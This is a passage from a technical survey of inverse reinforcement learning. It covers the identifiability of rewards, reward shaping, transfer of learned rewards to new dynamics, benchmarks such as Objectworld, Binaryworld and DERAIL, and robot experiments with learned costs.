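The learner still has to estimate μ_E from demonstrations. A sufficient number is 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ), which grows with the number of features, k. At γ = 0.9, no policy can collect more than 10 in total discounted reward. With that γ, an allowed error of ε = 1 and a failure probability of δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1,750 demonstrations for two features, 19,200 for fifteen, and 44 million for one feature per cell in a grid of 16,384 cells.

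These are worst-case figures, far above what Abbeel and Ng's own grid world needed. Part of the growth comes from how the proof measures distance. If the learner keeps the largest error in any single feature below ε, the same bound on value follows, and the number of demonstrations needed to estimate μ_E that precisely grows only with log k. A long list of features therefore requires fewer demonstrations than the formula suggests, though this does not solve the problem of an incomplete list.

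### When a feature is missing

The three routes are again A (4 km, paved), B (3 km, 2 km of it unpaved) and C (5 km, paved). The drivers average 3.9 km per trip, 0.4 km of it unpaved, and their costs are 1.95 per kilometre plus another 1.60 per unpaved kilometre.

Suppose the engineer lists distance as the only feature. A learner that never takes A and splits its trips 55 to 45 between B and C averages 3.9 km, the same as the expert. It matches the expert's feature expectations exactly, so ε is zero, but it drives 1.1 km of unpaved road per trip. Under the drivers' costs, it does worse than the expert by 0.7 × 1.60 = 1.12 per trip. More demonstrations would only confirm the 3.9 km average.

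The maximum entropy model gives a less extreme match. With distance as its only feature, it predicts about 33% for A, 38% for B and 28% for C, and its extra cost is 0.59 per trip. Comparing those shares with the drivers' 70, 20 and 10% shows that something is wrong.

A network given the same single feature hides the problem. Because the three routes differ in length, a nonlinear function of length can reproduce the drivers' shares exactly. That function gives 4 km the lowest cost, with 3 km higher by 1.25 and 5 km higher by 1.95, which implies that drivers prefer 4 km to 3 km. For two other towns joined by paved roads of 3 and 4 km, it predicts that 22% of drivers take the shorter road, whereas 88% do under the true costs.

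A nonlinear reward function can't make up for a missing input, and it can remove the evidence that one is missing. Using raw state as the input can help, because it contains whatever the engineer forgot to list, provided the sensors record it.

### Reward shaping

With raw inputs and a flexible network, the learner has many more rewards to choose from, including many that explain the same demonstrations. The best-known family of such rewards comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called a *potential*, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward for moving from s to s′:

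r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The h terms in AIRL have this form, and they cancel along a trajectory in the same way. If the potential is zero where the task ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same for every policy.

Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than shaping and rescaling by a positive factor may alter the best policy. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, their proof requires the dynamics to be "complete", and Jenner and colleagues (2022) proved a similar converse under weaker assumptions.

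Suppose a delivery robot starts at S, in front of two doors. The left door leads to room X, where a delivery earns a reward of 10, and the right door leads to room Y, where the reward is 4. Going through a door earns no reward, the trip ends with the delivery, and γ = 0.9. The table compares the true reward with two shaped versions, and its last two rows show what happens if builders later swap the corridors behind the doors.

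| | True reward | Shaped with Φ(S) = 5, Φ(X) = 2, Φ(Y) = 7 | Shaped with Φ(S) = 9, Φ(X) = 10, Φ(Y) = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left door | 0 | −3.2 | 0 |
| Right door | 0 | 1.3 | −5.4 |
| Delivery in X | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Delivery in Y | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| Total, left door to X | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Total, right door to Y | 3.6 | −1.4 | −5.4 |
| After the swap, left door to Y | 3.6 | −5.9 | 0 |
| After the swap, right door to X | 9 | 8.5 | −5.4 |

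In the original building, the left door is better by 5.4 in every column, but the individual entries have little in common. In the middle column, the right door looks attractive and a delivery in Y looks like a penalty. In the last column, deliveries are worth nothing and the right door carries a penalty. That column is the advantage function, the reward that the simpler form of AIRL learns.

### How a short feature list excludes the alternatives

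Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how many rewards fit a given policy. They assume an expert who chooses actions at random in proportion to exp(Q/λ), as in the maximum entropy model, where λ sets how random the choices are. If we know the policy π, the dynamics T and the discount factor, the rewards that produce this policy are

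r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ_{s′} T(s′|s, a) v(s′) + v(s),

where v can be any function of the state. Each choice of v gives one reward, and v is then the value function under that reward.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one, so n remain undetermined, one per state. For the map of Pittsburgh, over 300,000 numbers would remain undetermined, even with unlimited data.

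A linear reward can vary in only as many directions as it has features. Suppose the engineer gives the robot one feature, the value of the parcel it delivers, which is 10 in X, 4 in Y and 0 at the doors. The linear reward then can't represent either shaped column, because both assign a reward to using a door. If the expert behaves as in the maximum entropy model with λ = 1, the weight on the feature must be exactly 1 to produce a gap of 5.4. In general, a shaped alternative is possible only if the shaping term is itself a weighted sum of the features. This seldom happens with a few features that describe something else, but it can happen with a feature such as progress towards the goal, which is nearly a shaping term already.

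A network that can output any number for any state and action allows every choice of v. The demonstrations don't distinguish between these choices, so the result depends on the initial weights, the architecture and the penalties used in training.

Cao and colleagues remark that replacing states with features helps in fitting a model but doesn't significantly change the identification problem. This is consistent with the robot example. If the features distinguish the states and the reward can be any function of them, the same ambiguity reappears over the features. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few features removes the ambiguity, but it excludes true rewards as readily as false ones. For example, if the right door is heavy and the robot's owner dislikes the wear on its motor, the parcel feature can't represent that dislike.

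### When an equivalent reward stops being equivalent

After the corridors change places, the right door leads to the better room. The true reward favors that door, and so does the reward in the middle column, although it exaggerates the gap to 14.4. The advantage function still favors the left door, and taking it yields 5.4 less reward. All three fit the original demonstrations equally well.

The shaping formula still ranks the doors correctly if we recalculate the last column using the room each door now leads to. The left door then gets 0.9 × 4 − 9 = −5.4 and the right door gets 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0. But the stored reward has one number per door, and that number includes the potential of the old destination. Fu and colleagues generalize this argument. A reward stored by state and action has the form r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s), where T is the old dynamics, and the Φ terms no longer cancel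 once the dynamics change.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that, when the dynamics and discount factor are fixed, every reward that explains the expert in the maximum entropy model gives the same difference in value between any two policies. Even the logarithm of the expert's policy can serve as the reward for comparing policies. The exact reward matters for predicting behaviour under other dynamics or another discount factor, and for interpreting the reward itself.

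*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) turns this observation into a general test. A source of data is adequate for a given use of the reward if any changes to the reward that the data can't detect don't affect that use. Shaping doesn't change which policy is best in the demonstrated environment, so demonstrations from that environment are enough to find the best policy there. The paper extends the 1999 result to the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies, and its framework also explains why combining several sources reduces ambiguity.

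### Rewards that depend only on the state

The failing column in the table penalises an action. If the reward could depend only on the robot's position, both doors would have to get the same number. Fu and colleagues' theorem uses this restriction and requires no known features. It assumes that the true and learned rewards both depend only on the state, and that the learned reward reproduces the optimal policy in the training environment. Under a condition on the dynamics, the learned reward then equals the true one up to a constant, so it gives the right policy under any other dynamics.

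The condition, from Fu and colleagues, is that all states must be linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links joins them. The proof starts from the fact that any other state-only reward with the same optimal policy must have the form r(s) + γE[f(s′)] − f(s) for some function f. This reward can't depend on the action, so f must take the same value at every place the robot can choose to go from s. Since all states are linked, f is constant everywhere and adds only a constant to the reward.

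The robot's building doesn't satisfy the condition. Suppose the robot returns to S after each delivery. X and Y are linked because S leads to both, but no state leads to both S and X. Setting f to −10 at S and 0 in the rooms gives a state-only reward of 10 at S, 1 in X and −5 in Y, and the robot still prefers the left door. If the right door is then locked, pushing it leaves the robot at S. Under the true reward, delivering to X forever is worth 47.4 and pushing the locked door forever is worth 0. Under the learned reward, delivering is worth 57.4 and pushing the door is worth 100, so the robot pushes the door forever.

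Letting the robot wait at S during the demonstrations would fix this, because S would then lead to all three states. If the expert chose not to wait, that would show that S is not worth 10. Fu and colleagues mention such self-transitions as one way to satisfy their condition.

The theorem handles random transitions less well. Its proof replaces the average of f over possible next states with the value of f at each of them, which is safe only if the dynamics are deterministic. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) describes an environment in which every action leads to a uniformly random state. All states are linked, but the expert's actions don't affect which state comes next, so it acts at random whatever the reward. A reward with a bonus of 10 in one state and a constant reward therefore produce identical demonstrations. Fu and colleagues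 do assume determinism in their separate result that AIRL's reward network recovers the true reward.

Assuming that the true reward depends only on state also rules out many common rewards. Pittsburgh's drivers disliked turns, which are actions, and rewards for robot arms usually penalize motor torque. Fu and colleagues prove that the assumption can't be weakened if the reward must transfer to all possible dynamics, since only a state-only reward can give the right policy under every one of them.

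### What a single environment reveals

Kim and colleagues distinguish two degrees to which an expert's behaviour can determine the reward. An environment is *weakly identifiable* if the behaviour determines the total reward of each trajectory, up to a constant shared by all trajectories from the same start. It is *strongly identifiable* if the behaviour determines the reward of each state and action up to one constant. They prove that the maximum entropy model is always weakly identifiable when the dynamics and the starting state are deterministic. The result holds for any set of rewards and does not require features.

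In a deterministic environment, the expert can choose any possible trajectory, and chooses each with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The logarithm of the ratio of two trajectories' probabilities therefore equals the difference between their total rewards. Randomness breaks this connection. For example, if no action has any effect, the trajectory probabilities don't depend on the reward.

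Recovering individual rewards from trajectories requires enough variety among the trajectories. Without discounting, this means solving a system of linear equations with one equation per trajectory and one unknown per state-action pair. Each coefficient is the number of times the trajectory uses that pair, and the system has a unique solution if the matrix of counts has full rank. The robot has four unknowns (two doors and two deliveries) but only two possible trips, so its individual rewards remain undetermined.

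A known deadline can help determine the reward. At the last step, the expert's choice depends only on the immediate reward, while earlier choices also depend on later rewards. Kim and colleagues study such tasks with deterministic dynamics and a reward that doesn't change over time. Cao and colleagues extend the analysis to random dynamics and to tasks with a known final reward. They note that the learner needs many separate trajectories to estimate how the policy changes as the deadline approaches.

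More data can reduce only part of the uncertainty in the robot example. With λ = 1, a gap of 5.4 means that the expert takes the right door on about one trip in 222. A set of fifty demonstrations has about a four in five chance of containing no such trip, in which case the learner can conclude only that the left door is much better. With a few thousand trips, the learner can estimate the total gap fairly well, but even knowing that it is exactly 5.4 would not rule out any column in the table. An expert who never makes a mistake provides even less information, because the choices show which door is better but not by how much.

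### Watching the same expert in different environments

Demonstrations from a second environment can remove ambiguity that more demonstrations from the first cannot. In the original building, the gap of 5.4 equals the difference between the doors' own rewards plus 0.9 times the difference between the rooms. After the swap, the same expert prefers the right door by 5.4, so the doors' difference minus 0.9 times the rooms' difference equals −5.4. Adding the two equations shows that the doors are equally good, and subtracting them shows that X is worth 6 more than Y. The rewards in both shaped columns do not satisfy the second equation.

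Cao and colleagues prove the general result without assuming features. A learner given the policies of two experts with the same reward but different dynamics or discount factors can recover the reward up to a constant, provided that no pair of non-constant potentials, one for each environment, produces the same shaping terms in both.

Swapping the corridors doesn't fully meet this requirement. Every trip ends in exactly one delivery, so adding the same amount to both rooms' rewards doesn't change behavior in either building. A third option that skipped the delivery would reveal that amount. Cao and colleagues also warn that two environments can satisfy the condition and still be nearly alike. Solving the equations then turns small errors in the estimated policies into large errors in the reward.

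Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) describe two further studies in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Rolland and colleagues (2022) studied learning from several experts and, like Cao and colleagues, showed that sufficiently different dynamics determine the reward up to a constant when the experts' policies are known exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) asked when a reward learned from actual demonstrations transfers to a new environment. As the 2026 paper describes them, both studies set conditions on the dynamics rather than on a list of features. Each environment reveals some directions in the space of rewards, and a learned reward transfers to the extent that the directions that matter in the new environment overlap with those already revealed.

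### Choosing among the rewards that remain

If no second environment is available, someone has to choose a reward on other grounds. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* makes that choice explicit through its normalisation. The method needs no hand-crafted features, and its guarantees cover general function approximators, including neural networks, with separate terms for errors in the estimated policy and in the Q-function.

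In the robot's case, the learned reward depends heavily on the choice of normalisation. Each room offers only one action, so a normalisation that sets one action per state to zero fixes both deliveries at zero. If it also sets the right door to zero, the left door must be worth 5.4, and the learned reward will fail after the swap. If the user instead states that the deliveries are worth 10 and 4 and the right door is worth zero, the method returns the true reward. The user is then supplying much the same knowledge that the engineer put into the parcel feature.

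A good fit doesn't confirm that the maximum entropy model is right. The paper points out that any policy that gives every action a positive probability has some reward that explains it, even if the person following the policy isn't maximising anything. The method still returns a well-defined reward, but that reward need not be what motivates the person.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider all the rewards compatible with the demonstrations. They use no features and give each state-action pair its own reward. They sort earlier methods by how they handle the ambiguity. Many pick one compatible reward, which may be the wrong one. Others minimise the worst-case loss, which can be overly cautious and is generally hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli instead minimise the average loss over a bounded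 part of the set of compatible rewards.

The learner only has to plan once to do this, because a policy's value is linear in the reward. Its average value over many rewards therefore equals its value under the average reward, or *centroid*. Averaging the three columns of the table gives −1.07 for the left door, −1.37 for the right, 6 for X and 0.33 for Y. After the swap, the left door has a total of −0.77 and the right door 4.03, so the robot correctly chooses the right door.

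It would make the wrong choice if the last column counted four times, so the weights need justification. A common approach gives equal weight to every reward whose entries lie between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli show that this apparently neutral weighting favours some expert policies over others before any demonstrations arrive, and they construct weights that avoid the bias. Averaging with those weights is sensible when nothing else is known, but it can't recover the expert's own reward, which may be far from the average.

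### Choosing where to watch the expert

When a second environment is possible, it makes sense to choose it well. Villin and colleagues let the learner pick the dynamics for each new demonstration from a fixed set. Their theory assumes that the reward is linear in a known list of features, with bounded weights, and that the expert follows the maximum entropy model with a known degree of randomness.

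The method measures how informative an environment is by how much a small change in the weights alters the expert's best policy there. If a change has no effect on the policy, no number of demonstrations in that environment can detect it. Such changes come from shaping and from rewards in states the expert can't reach. The method first cycles through all the environments for a rough estimate of the reward. It then collects demonstrations wherever the current estimate suggests there is most left to learn.

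Their bound on the loss in a new environment has two parts. The first falls roughly in inverse proportion to the total number of demonstrations. The second depends on whether the new environment is sensitive to directions that none of the available environments reveal, and more demonstrations don't reduce it. It is zero if the available environments cover everything that matters in the new one.

Tests of the method used small random environments with 20 states and five actions, and features that only indicate the state and action. The measure was the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations. In the more uneven of two training sets, the loss was 0.13 for active choice without the initial cycle, 0.20 for simple rotation, 0.24 for a reward learned in a single environment and 0.20 for copying the expert's actions from a single environment. Copying also had a lower loss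 than the single-environment reward in the other training set, 0.15 against 0.18. In these worst cases, a reward learned in one environment therefore transferred no better than a copied policy, although better transfer is the usual argument for learning rewards.

In a set of 100 mazes with rewards at three goals, active choice reached the same level with 20 demonstrations as rotation did with 100. Active choice often picked mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. These mazes are useful because an expert who wanders at random through the open part shows that the ordinary cells are all worth the same, which walks to a goal show less directly.

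So far the method works only for finite environments and linear rewards. Villin and colleagues propose extending it to networks by treating the last hidden layer as the features. The bound would then apply if the true reward is a weighted sum of the features that layer has learned, which nobody can check from the demonstrations alone.

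## Tests in small worlds where the true reward is known

In a simulated grid, researchers can check a learned reward directly because they wrote the true one. The grid is also small enough for a computer to find the best policy exactly, both for the true reward and for the learned one. Most tests compare the two policies by their *expected value difference*:

EVD = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ) | π*] − E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ) | π̂].

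Here r is the true reward, π* is the best policy for r, and π̂ is the best policy for the learned reward. The score is the true reward lost by following π̂ instead of π*, so 0 is perfect. For the delivery robot, the advantage function scores 0 in the original building and 5.4 after the corridors change places.

A perfect score on the training map doesn't show that the learner found the right reward. Levine and colleagues also score each learned reward on four new random *transfer* maps, without further demonstrations. In their highway simulator, the true reward favoured speed except near police vehicles. With yes-or-no features, the Gaussian process was only modestly better than older methods on the training roads but much better on the transfer roads. The older methods had found rewards that worked on one road but didn't capture the rule about speed near police.

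### Objectworld

Levine and colleagues also designed Objectworld, a grid with coloured objects scattered at random. The agent can move in four directions or stay still. A cell has a positive reward if it is within 3 cells of an object of colour 1 and within 2 cells of an object of colour 2. The reward is negative if the cell is within range of colour 1 only, and zero otherwise. Other colours don't affect the reward. The features are either the distances to the nearest object of each colour, or a long list of yes-or-no values for whether each distance is below each possible threshold.

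A weighted sum can't represent the true reward with either kind of feature. Coming within range of colour 1 changes the sum by the same amount wherever colour 2 is, but it should raise the reward near colour 2 and lower it elsewhere. With the yes-or-no features, adding one more for "near both" solves this. If the rewards are +1 and −1, a weight of −1 on "near colour 1" and +2 on "near both" gives the exact reward. With the distance features, a linear reward also can't represent the sharp cut-offs at 2 and 3 cells, and Levine and colleagues found that linear maximum entropy IRL did even worse with them than with the yes-or-no features.

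Wulfmeier and colleagues ran their comparison on a 32 by 32 grid. The demonstrations came from the best policy for the true reward, with 30% of the actions replaced by random ones. (In the original version, the world is random instead, and each action has a 30% chance of moving the agent in a different direction.) Like the linear model and the Gaussian process, their network took only one cell's features at a time as input.

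Linear maximum entropy IRL could not capture the reward well. The Gaussian process learned a good reward from few demonstrations. In Levine and colleagues' own tests, it performed as well as the true reward with only 16 paths of eight steps. The network needed more demonstrations but reached a similar level with both kinds of feature, on both training and transfer maps.

Wulfmeier and colleagues argue that the need for extra data won't matter for robots that collect data by themselves. That is reasonable for a car that records its owner's driving, but less so when each demonstration takes an expert's time.

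Wulfmeier and colleagues also added more distractor colours. Both nonlinear methods still worked, though the network overfitted slightly more, which they attribute to its spare capacity fitting the noise. The Gaussian process has an advantage here because a penalty pushes most of its relevance weights towards zero, whereas the network's ordinary weight decay doesn't select features in this way.

Levine and colleagues' earlier method, which builds conjunctions, did worse than their Gaussian process on the yes-or-no version of Objectworld, even though the missing feature there is a conjunction. The earlier method assumes an optimal expert, so it built an overly complicated reward that made the expert's mistakes look optimal. According to Wulfmeier and colleagues, Choi and Kim's Bayesian version did about as well as the Gaussian process in Choi and Kim's own tests.

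On this benchmark, the network was no more accurate than older nonlinear methods and needed more data than the best of them. Its advantage was that the time needed to evaluate a reward doesn't grow with the number of demonstrations. The linear model failed, but Levine and colleagues say they deliberately chose tasks that are hard for linear rewards and would expect linear methods to do comparably well given good features.

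### Binaryworld

Wulfmeier and colleagues designed a second world in which no single pair of features matters much. Every cell is randomly blue or red. A cell's features are nine yes-or-no values, one for each cell in the 3 by 3 block centred on it, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise.

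If the rewards are +1 and −1, no weighted sum of the nine inputs can produce them. Turning a red cell blue in a block with three blue cells raises the reward from 0 to 1, so that cell's weight would have to be +1. Turning the same cell blue in a block that already has four blue cells lowers the reward from 1 to −1, so the weight would have to be −2. A weighted sum cannot even rank the patterns correctly, because the weight would have to be both positive and negative.

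Even a linear model trained directly on the true rewards of all 512 patterns would do badly. Of these patterns, 126 have a positive reward, 126 a negative one and 260 a reward of zero. The best least-squares fit gives every blue cell a weight of about −0.11 and explains only about 5.5% of the variation in reward. It predicts the highest reward for an all-red block, whose true reward is zero.

The Gaussian process can represent the reward, but its assumption that similar features mean similar rewards is wrong here. Changing one cell of a four-blue pattern gives the opposite reward in five of the nine possible cases and zero reward in the other four. Two four-blue patterns have the same reward even if they differ in eight of their nine cells. Learning which features are relevant doesn't help, because all nine matter equally.

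Conjunctions can also represent the reward, but each one covers only a single colour pattern, so 252 are needed even if every other pattern has a reward of zero by default. Learning the reward for one pattern also doesn't help predict the reward for another.

A network can use far fewer parts because its hidden units can add up the inputs. If n is the number of blue cells, the exact reward is

r = max(0, n − 3) − 3·max(0, n − 4) + 3·max(0, n − 5) − max(0, n − 6).

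For n = 5, this gives 2 − 3 + 0 − 0 = −1. Each max term is one rectified linear unit, the type of hidden unit Wulfmeier and colleagues used, so four units are enough. Training may well find a different solution, but any network that learns to count will also output the correct reward for patterns that weren't in its training data.

In the experiments, the network learned the reward with high accuracy, while the Gaussian process needed many more demonstrations. After 128 demonstrations, the Gaussian process was correct for some patterns it had encountered but inaccurate for new ones, and its reward map was too smooth. Wulfmeier and colleagues also found that Choi and Kim's conjunction method did poorly, as the counting argument predicts.

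An engineer who knew the rule could make this task easy for a linear reward by defining one feature for "exactly four blue" and another for "exactly five blue", with weights of +1 and −1. The number of blue cells would not work as a feature, because the reward would then have to rise or fall steadily with the count. Unlike the network, the linear model depends on an engineer knowing that exact counts matter.

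### Removing the given features

Wulfmeier and colleagues tried their raw-input network on both worlds. With more demonstrations, its performance approached that of the network that was given features. It could not do better, because the simulator computes the true reward directly from those features. Wulfmeier and colleagues acknowledge this and call the features optimal.

The designer of the raw-input network still chooses how much of the surrounding grid can influence each cell's predicted reward. The first two of the network's five layers use 3 by 3 filters. If the other layers process each cell separately, each reward can depend only on a 5 by 5 window. This is enough for Binaryworld, but in Objectworld an object exactly three cells away in the same row or column affects the reward and lies outside the window. Only 4 of the 29 cells within range of colour 1 fall outside it, so the effect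 should be small. A rule with a range of ten cells would need a network with a larger window.

Wulfmeier and colleagues argue that learned features will matter more in practice because hand-made summaries of raw data, such as images, lose information. This is plausible, but their experiment can't test it because the engineered features include every feature the reward uses. A direct test would remove the distance to colour 2 from the feature list but leave the objects on the raw grid.

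The distractors are also easier to handle than the irrelevant features in real demonstrations. The simulator places colours at random, so a distractor correlates with high reward only by chance, and more data makes this rarer. Real drivers may slow down near schools that also have speed cameras, and more recordings of the same streets won't separate the two causes. The transfer maps don't test for this kind of spurious feature, because they come from the same random process as the training maps.

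Objectworld and Binaryworld also avoid most of the ambiguity caused by reward shaping, because the reward depends only on the cell and the agent can always stay where it is. If the expert follows the maximum entropy model, any two state-only rewards that produce the same policy across the full grid differ only by a constant. The learner also knows the dynamics exactly and can solve the whole task after each update. A good score in these worlds is therefore weak evidence that a method can learn rewards that depend on actions, or learn when the dynamics are unknown.

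### Later results on the same worlds

The Gaussian process's trouble with Binaryworld comes from measuring similarity on the original inputs. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015) added a second Gaussian process that first transforms the features. Patterns with the same reward were thoroughly mixed with others in the original space but formed clusters in the transformed one. Both versions did well on the Binaryworld training maps, but the deep version was significantly better on the transfer maps. Jin and colleagues did not compare either version with a neural network. Their result suggests that the benefit comes from learning an intermediate representation, whether or not a neural network does it.

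A much smaller model has since beaten the network on Objectworld. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the reward depend on the distance between a state's features and one learned point, with one adjustable number per feature. They measure this distance in hyperbolic space, a curved space whose volume grows exponentially with radius. On 32 by 32 grids with 50 objects, both of their hyperbolic models outperformed linear maximum entropy IRL and the deep network on both training and transfer maps.

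The form of the hyperbolic reward happens to suit Objectworld. For a point with positive coordinates, the best distance from colour 1 increases with the distance from colour 2. The reward can therefore favour being near colour 1 when colour 2 is close and further from colour 1 when it isn't, which is the interaction that neither a weighted sum nor an ordinary squared distance can represent.

Rusu and colleagues also fitted models to the paths of museum visitors, whose true reward is unknown. The more strongly curved hyperbolic model predicted the paths best, using 15 parameters while the network used 1,601. There were only 18 training paths and four test paths, so this is weak evidence about museum visitors in general. But together with the Objectworld result, it suggests that a well-chosen nonlinear form can help more than a large number of parameters when data are scarce.

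A map of the learned reward can show problems that expected value difference misses. In a 10 by 10 Objectworld, *CWAE-IRL* (2019) found that deep maximum entropy IRL overestimated the reward in several places and tended to assign negative rewards to cells that the demonstrations seldom visited. This can happen because training lowers a cell's reward whenever the model predicts more visits than the demonstrators made. If the demonstrators avoided a cell only because it was out of their way, the penalty is a mistake. The evidence is one example grid and an unmodified public implementation.

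*Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (Kalweit, Werling and colleagues, 2020) reports training speedups of up to several orders of magnitude over linear and deep maximum entropy IRL on Objectworld. Its method avoids solving the task again after every reward update.

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the same benchmark name is used for different reward rules. In Jin and colleagues' description, the reward is positive within 1 step of red and 3 steps of blue. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) uses a version with 100 cells, 16 yes-or-no features and experts whose rewards are weighted sums of those features. A linear model could therefore succeed on this version, although it fails on the original, where the reward is not a weighted sum of the features.

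### Testing one ability at a time

A poor score on Objectworld doesn't show which part of a method failed. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduces a set of small tasks that each test one ability. Methods that learn from demonstrations get as many expert steps as training steps, usually 500,000, so a shortage of data can't explain the failures. The score is the true reward that each method's policy collects.

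In one task, the agent sees a position on a 5 by 5 grid along with 20 random numbers. Copying the expert's actions was nearly optimal, and some adversarial methods did noticeably worse. In another task, the agent sees 50 numbers and has to say which half has the larger sum. Copying matched the expert, but most reward-learning methods fell short. State-only rewards were bound to do poorly because the true reward in this task depends on the action. For rewards that include the action, a lack of expressive power is unlikely to explain the shortfall, since a linear rule on the raw inputs is enough. Copying did little better than chance at following a curve or sorting a list, while several reward-learning methods did well on these tasks.

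No form of reward can make up for demonstrations that never visit the relevant states. In one task, the expert always turns right, towards the best of four endpoints. The learner starts on the left branch, where turning left earns 1 and turning right loses 1. Methods that learned a reward for each state and action did worse than random, because the demonstrations contained only right turns. Methods that learned a reward for each state alone performed close to random, the best one can expect without information about the left branch.

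Freire and colleagues also compared different implementations of the same algorithm. On the curve-following task, one version of AIRL came close to the expert and another did worse than a random policy. Some versions of GAIL favoured long episodes regardless of the task, while another favoured ending them early. When two methods come from different codebases, a gap between their scores may therefore have nothing to do with how they represent the reward.

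## Experiments on robots, video games and language models

Experiments on real robots usually have no true reward to compare a learned reward against, so researchers judge the learned reward by how well a policy trained on it does the task. They can test the policy that was trained alongside the reward, or train a new policy on the finished reward, which is called re-optimisation. Only re-optimisation tests whether the reward is useful without the policy it was trained with.

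### Plates and almonds

Finn and colleagues made the early case for learning costs with neural networks using a PR2, a two-armed research robot. The robot had to place a plate gently into a given slot of a dish rack and, in a separate task, pour almonds from one cup into another. People demonstrated both tasks by guiding the robot's arm by hand. The paper's main text gives 25 to 30 demonstrations per task, while its appendix gives 20 for the plate and 30 for the almonds. Finn and colleagues had also tried writing a cost for the plate task by hand, but it produced a fast, forceful motion that cracked a plate.

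The baseline was relative entropy IRL, one of the older methods that draw all their samples from one fixed distribution. A plate trial succeeded if the plate ended up unbroken in the right slot. The pouring score was the share of 15 almonds that landed in the target cup.

| Task and form of cost | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, policy trained with the cost | Guided cost learning, re-optimised |
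|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, affine | 0% | 0% | none reported |

The gap on the plate task is evidence for better sampling rather than for networks, because relative entropy IRL used the same kind of network. Both methods learned from about the same number of sampled trajectories (100 and 90), but guided cost learning kept moving its samples towards motions with a low cost under the cost function learned so far. In simulated tests, which included pushing a peg into a hole, the older methods generally did no better with more samples, because the new samples came from the same distribution as the old ones.

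The evidence for networks is in the bottom row, where the affine cost got no almonds into the target cup. This cost has no hidden layers and equals ‖Ax + b‖² plus the usual torque penalty, where x is the list of inputs. Finn and colleagues point out that a quadratic cost like this is a linear cost whose features are the squares and products of the inputs. It probably failed because the robot has to keep its own cup upright until it reaches the target and only then tip it. Under a quadratic cost, the best tilt can change only at a constant rate with distance from the target, so the robot would already be tipping its cup on the way.

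Finn and colleagues showed that a network can outperform a linear cost on the same inputs. They did not test a linear cost with features designed for pouring, although an engineer could have added one for "tilted while away from the target". Their result therefore does not show that a network can outperform good hand-crafted features.

The "raw state" inputs were also partly processed. For the plate, the cost network received 18 numbers giving the velocities of three points on the gripper and their positions relative to their target positions, so the goal was always at zero. For pouring, it received 26 numbers, and the only information about the target cup's location came from two image points found by an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress an image and reconstruct it. Finn and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 3,000 images from the demonstrations.

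They tried to learn a cost directly from pixels, but found the problem "too underdetermined to succeed". They also expected the method of demonstration to cause problems, since images recorded while a person guides the arm look very different from images the robot records on its own. A network could then distinguish good behaviour from bad by detecting the person.

Even with compact inputs, the simulated robot failed to insert the peg when Finn and colleagues removed the penalty on abrupt changes in the slope of the cost. That penalty improved results in all four settings they tried, and the penalty on costs that rise during a demonstration improved results in three. They also initialised the network to pass its inputs through unchanged, which helped the learned cost generalise.

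### A cost that is right only locally

The policy trained alongside the cost function got about 13 of the 15 almonds into the cup, while a new policy trained on the finished cost function got about five in. Finn and colleagues attribute the drop to a cost function that explains the demonstrations only locally.

Training constrains the cost only where there are demonstrations or samples. The sampler began with a controller fitted to the demonstrations and changed slowly, so training mostly compared motions that were already fairly sensible. A policy trained from scratch also tries motions unlike any of these, and the network has to extrapolate their cost. For example, it might assign a low cost to tipping the cup far from the target because neither the demonstrations nor the samples included that motion.

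While the cost function is still being trained, the next round of samples tends to expose such a mistake, and the next update corrects it. Once the cost function is fixed, there are no more updates to correct the mistake, so the policy can settle on the bad motion.

Finn and colleagues trained the successful pouring policy on the test position of the cup while still learning the cost, whereas for re-optimisation they reused an existing cost at new positions. The drop in score therefore combines the effects of freezing the cost and moving the cup. The plate cost did transfer to new slots, perhaps because its inputs were measured from the target, so a new slot gave the network similar values to the old one.

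For hard tasks, Finn and colleagues suggest keeping the policy and discarding the cost function. This is a reasonable way to get a robot to pour, but it requires repeating cost learning for each new cup position, which loses much of the advantage of learning a cost function over copying the demonstrator.

### AIRL with moved walls and missing legs

Fu and colleagues tested re-optimisation directly by learning a reward in one simulated environment, holding it fixed, and training a new policy on it in an environment with different dynamics. Their experts were policies trained on a known reward, which the researchers could use to score the results exactly.

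Fu and colleagues started with random worlds of 16 states and four actions, where the agent was rewarded only for acting in one particular state. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward up to a constant. With a reward that could also depend on the action, it recovered a shaped advantage function. After they replaced the dynamics, the state-only reward still gave optimal behaviour, while the action-dependent reward gave behaviour only slightly better than random.

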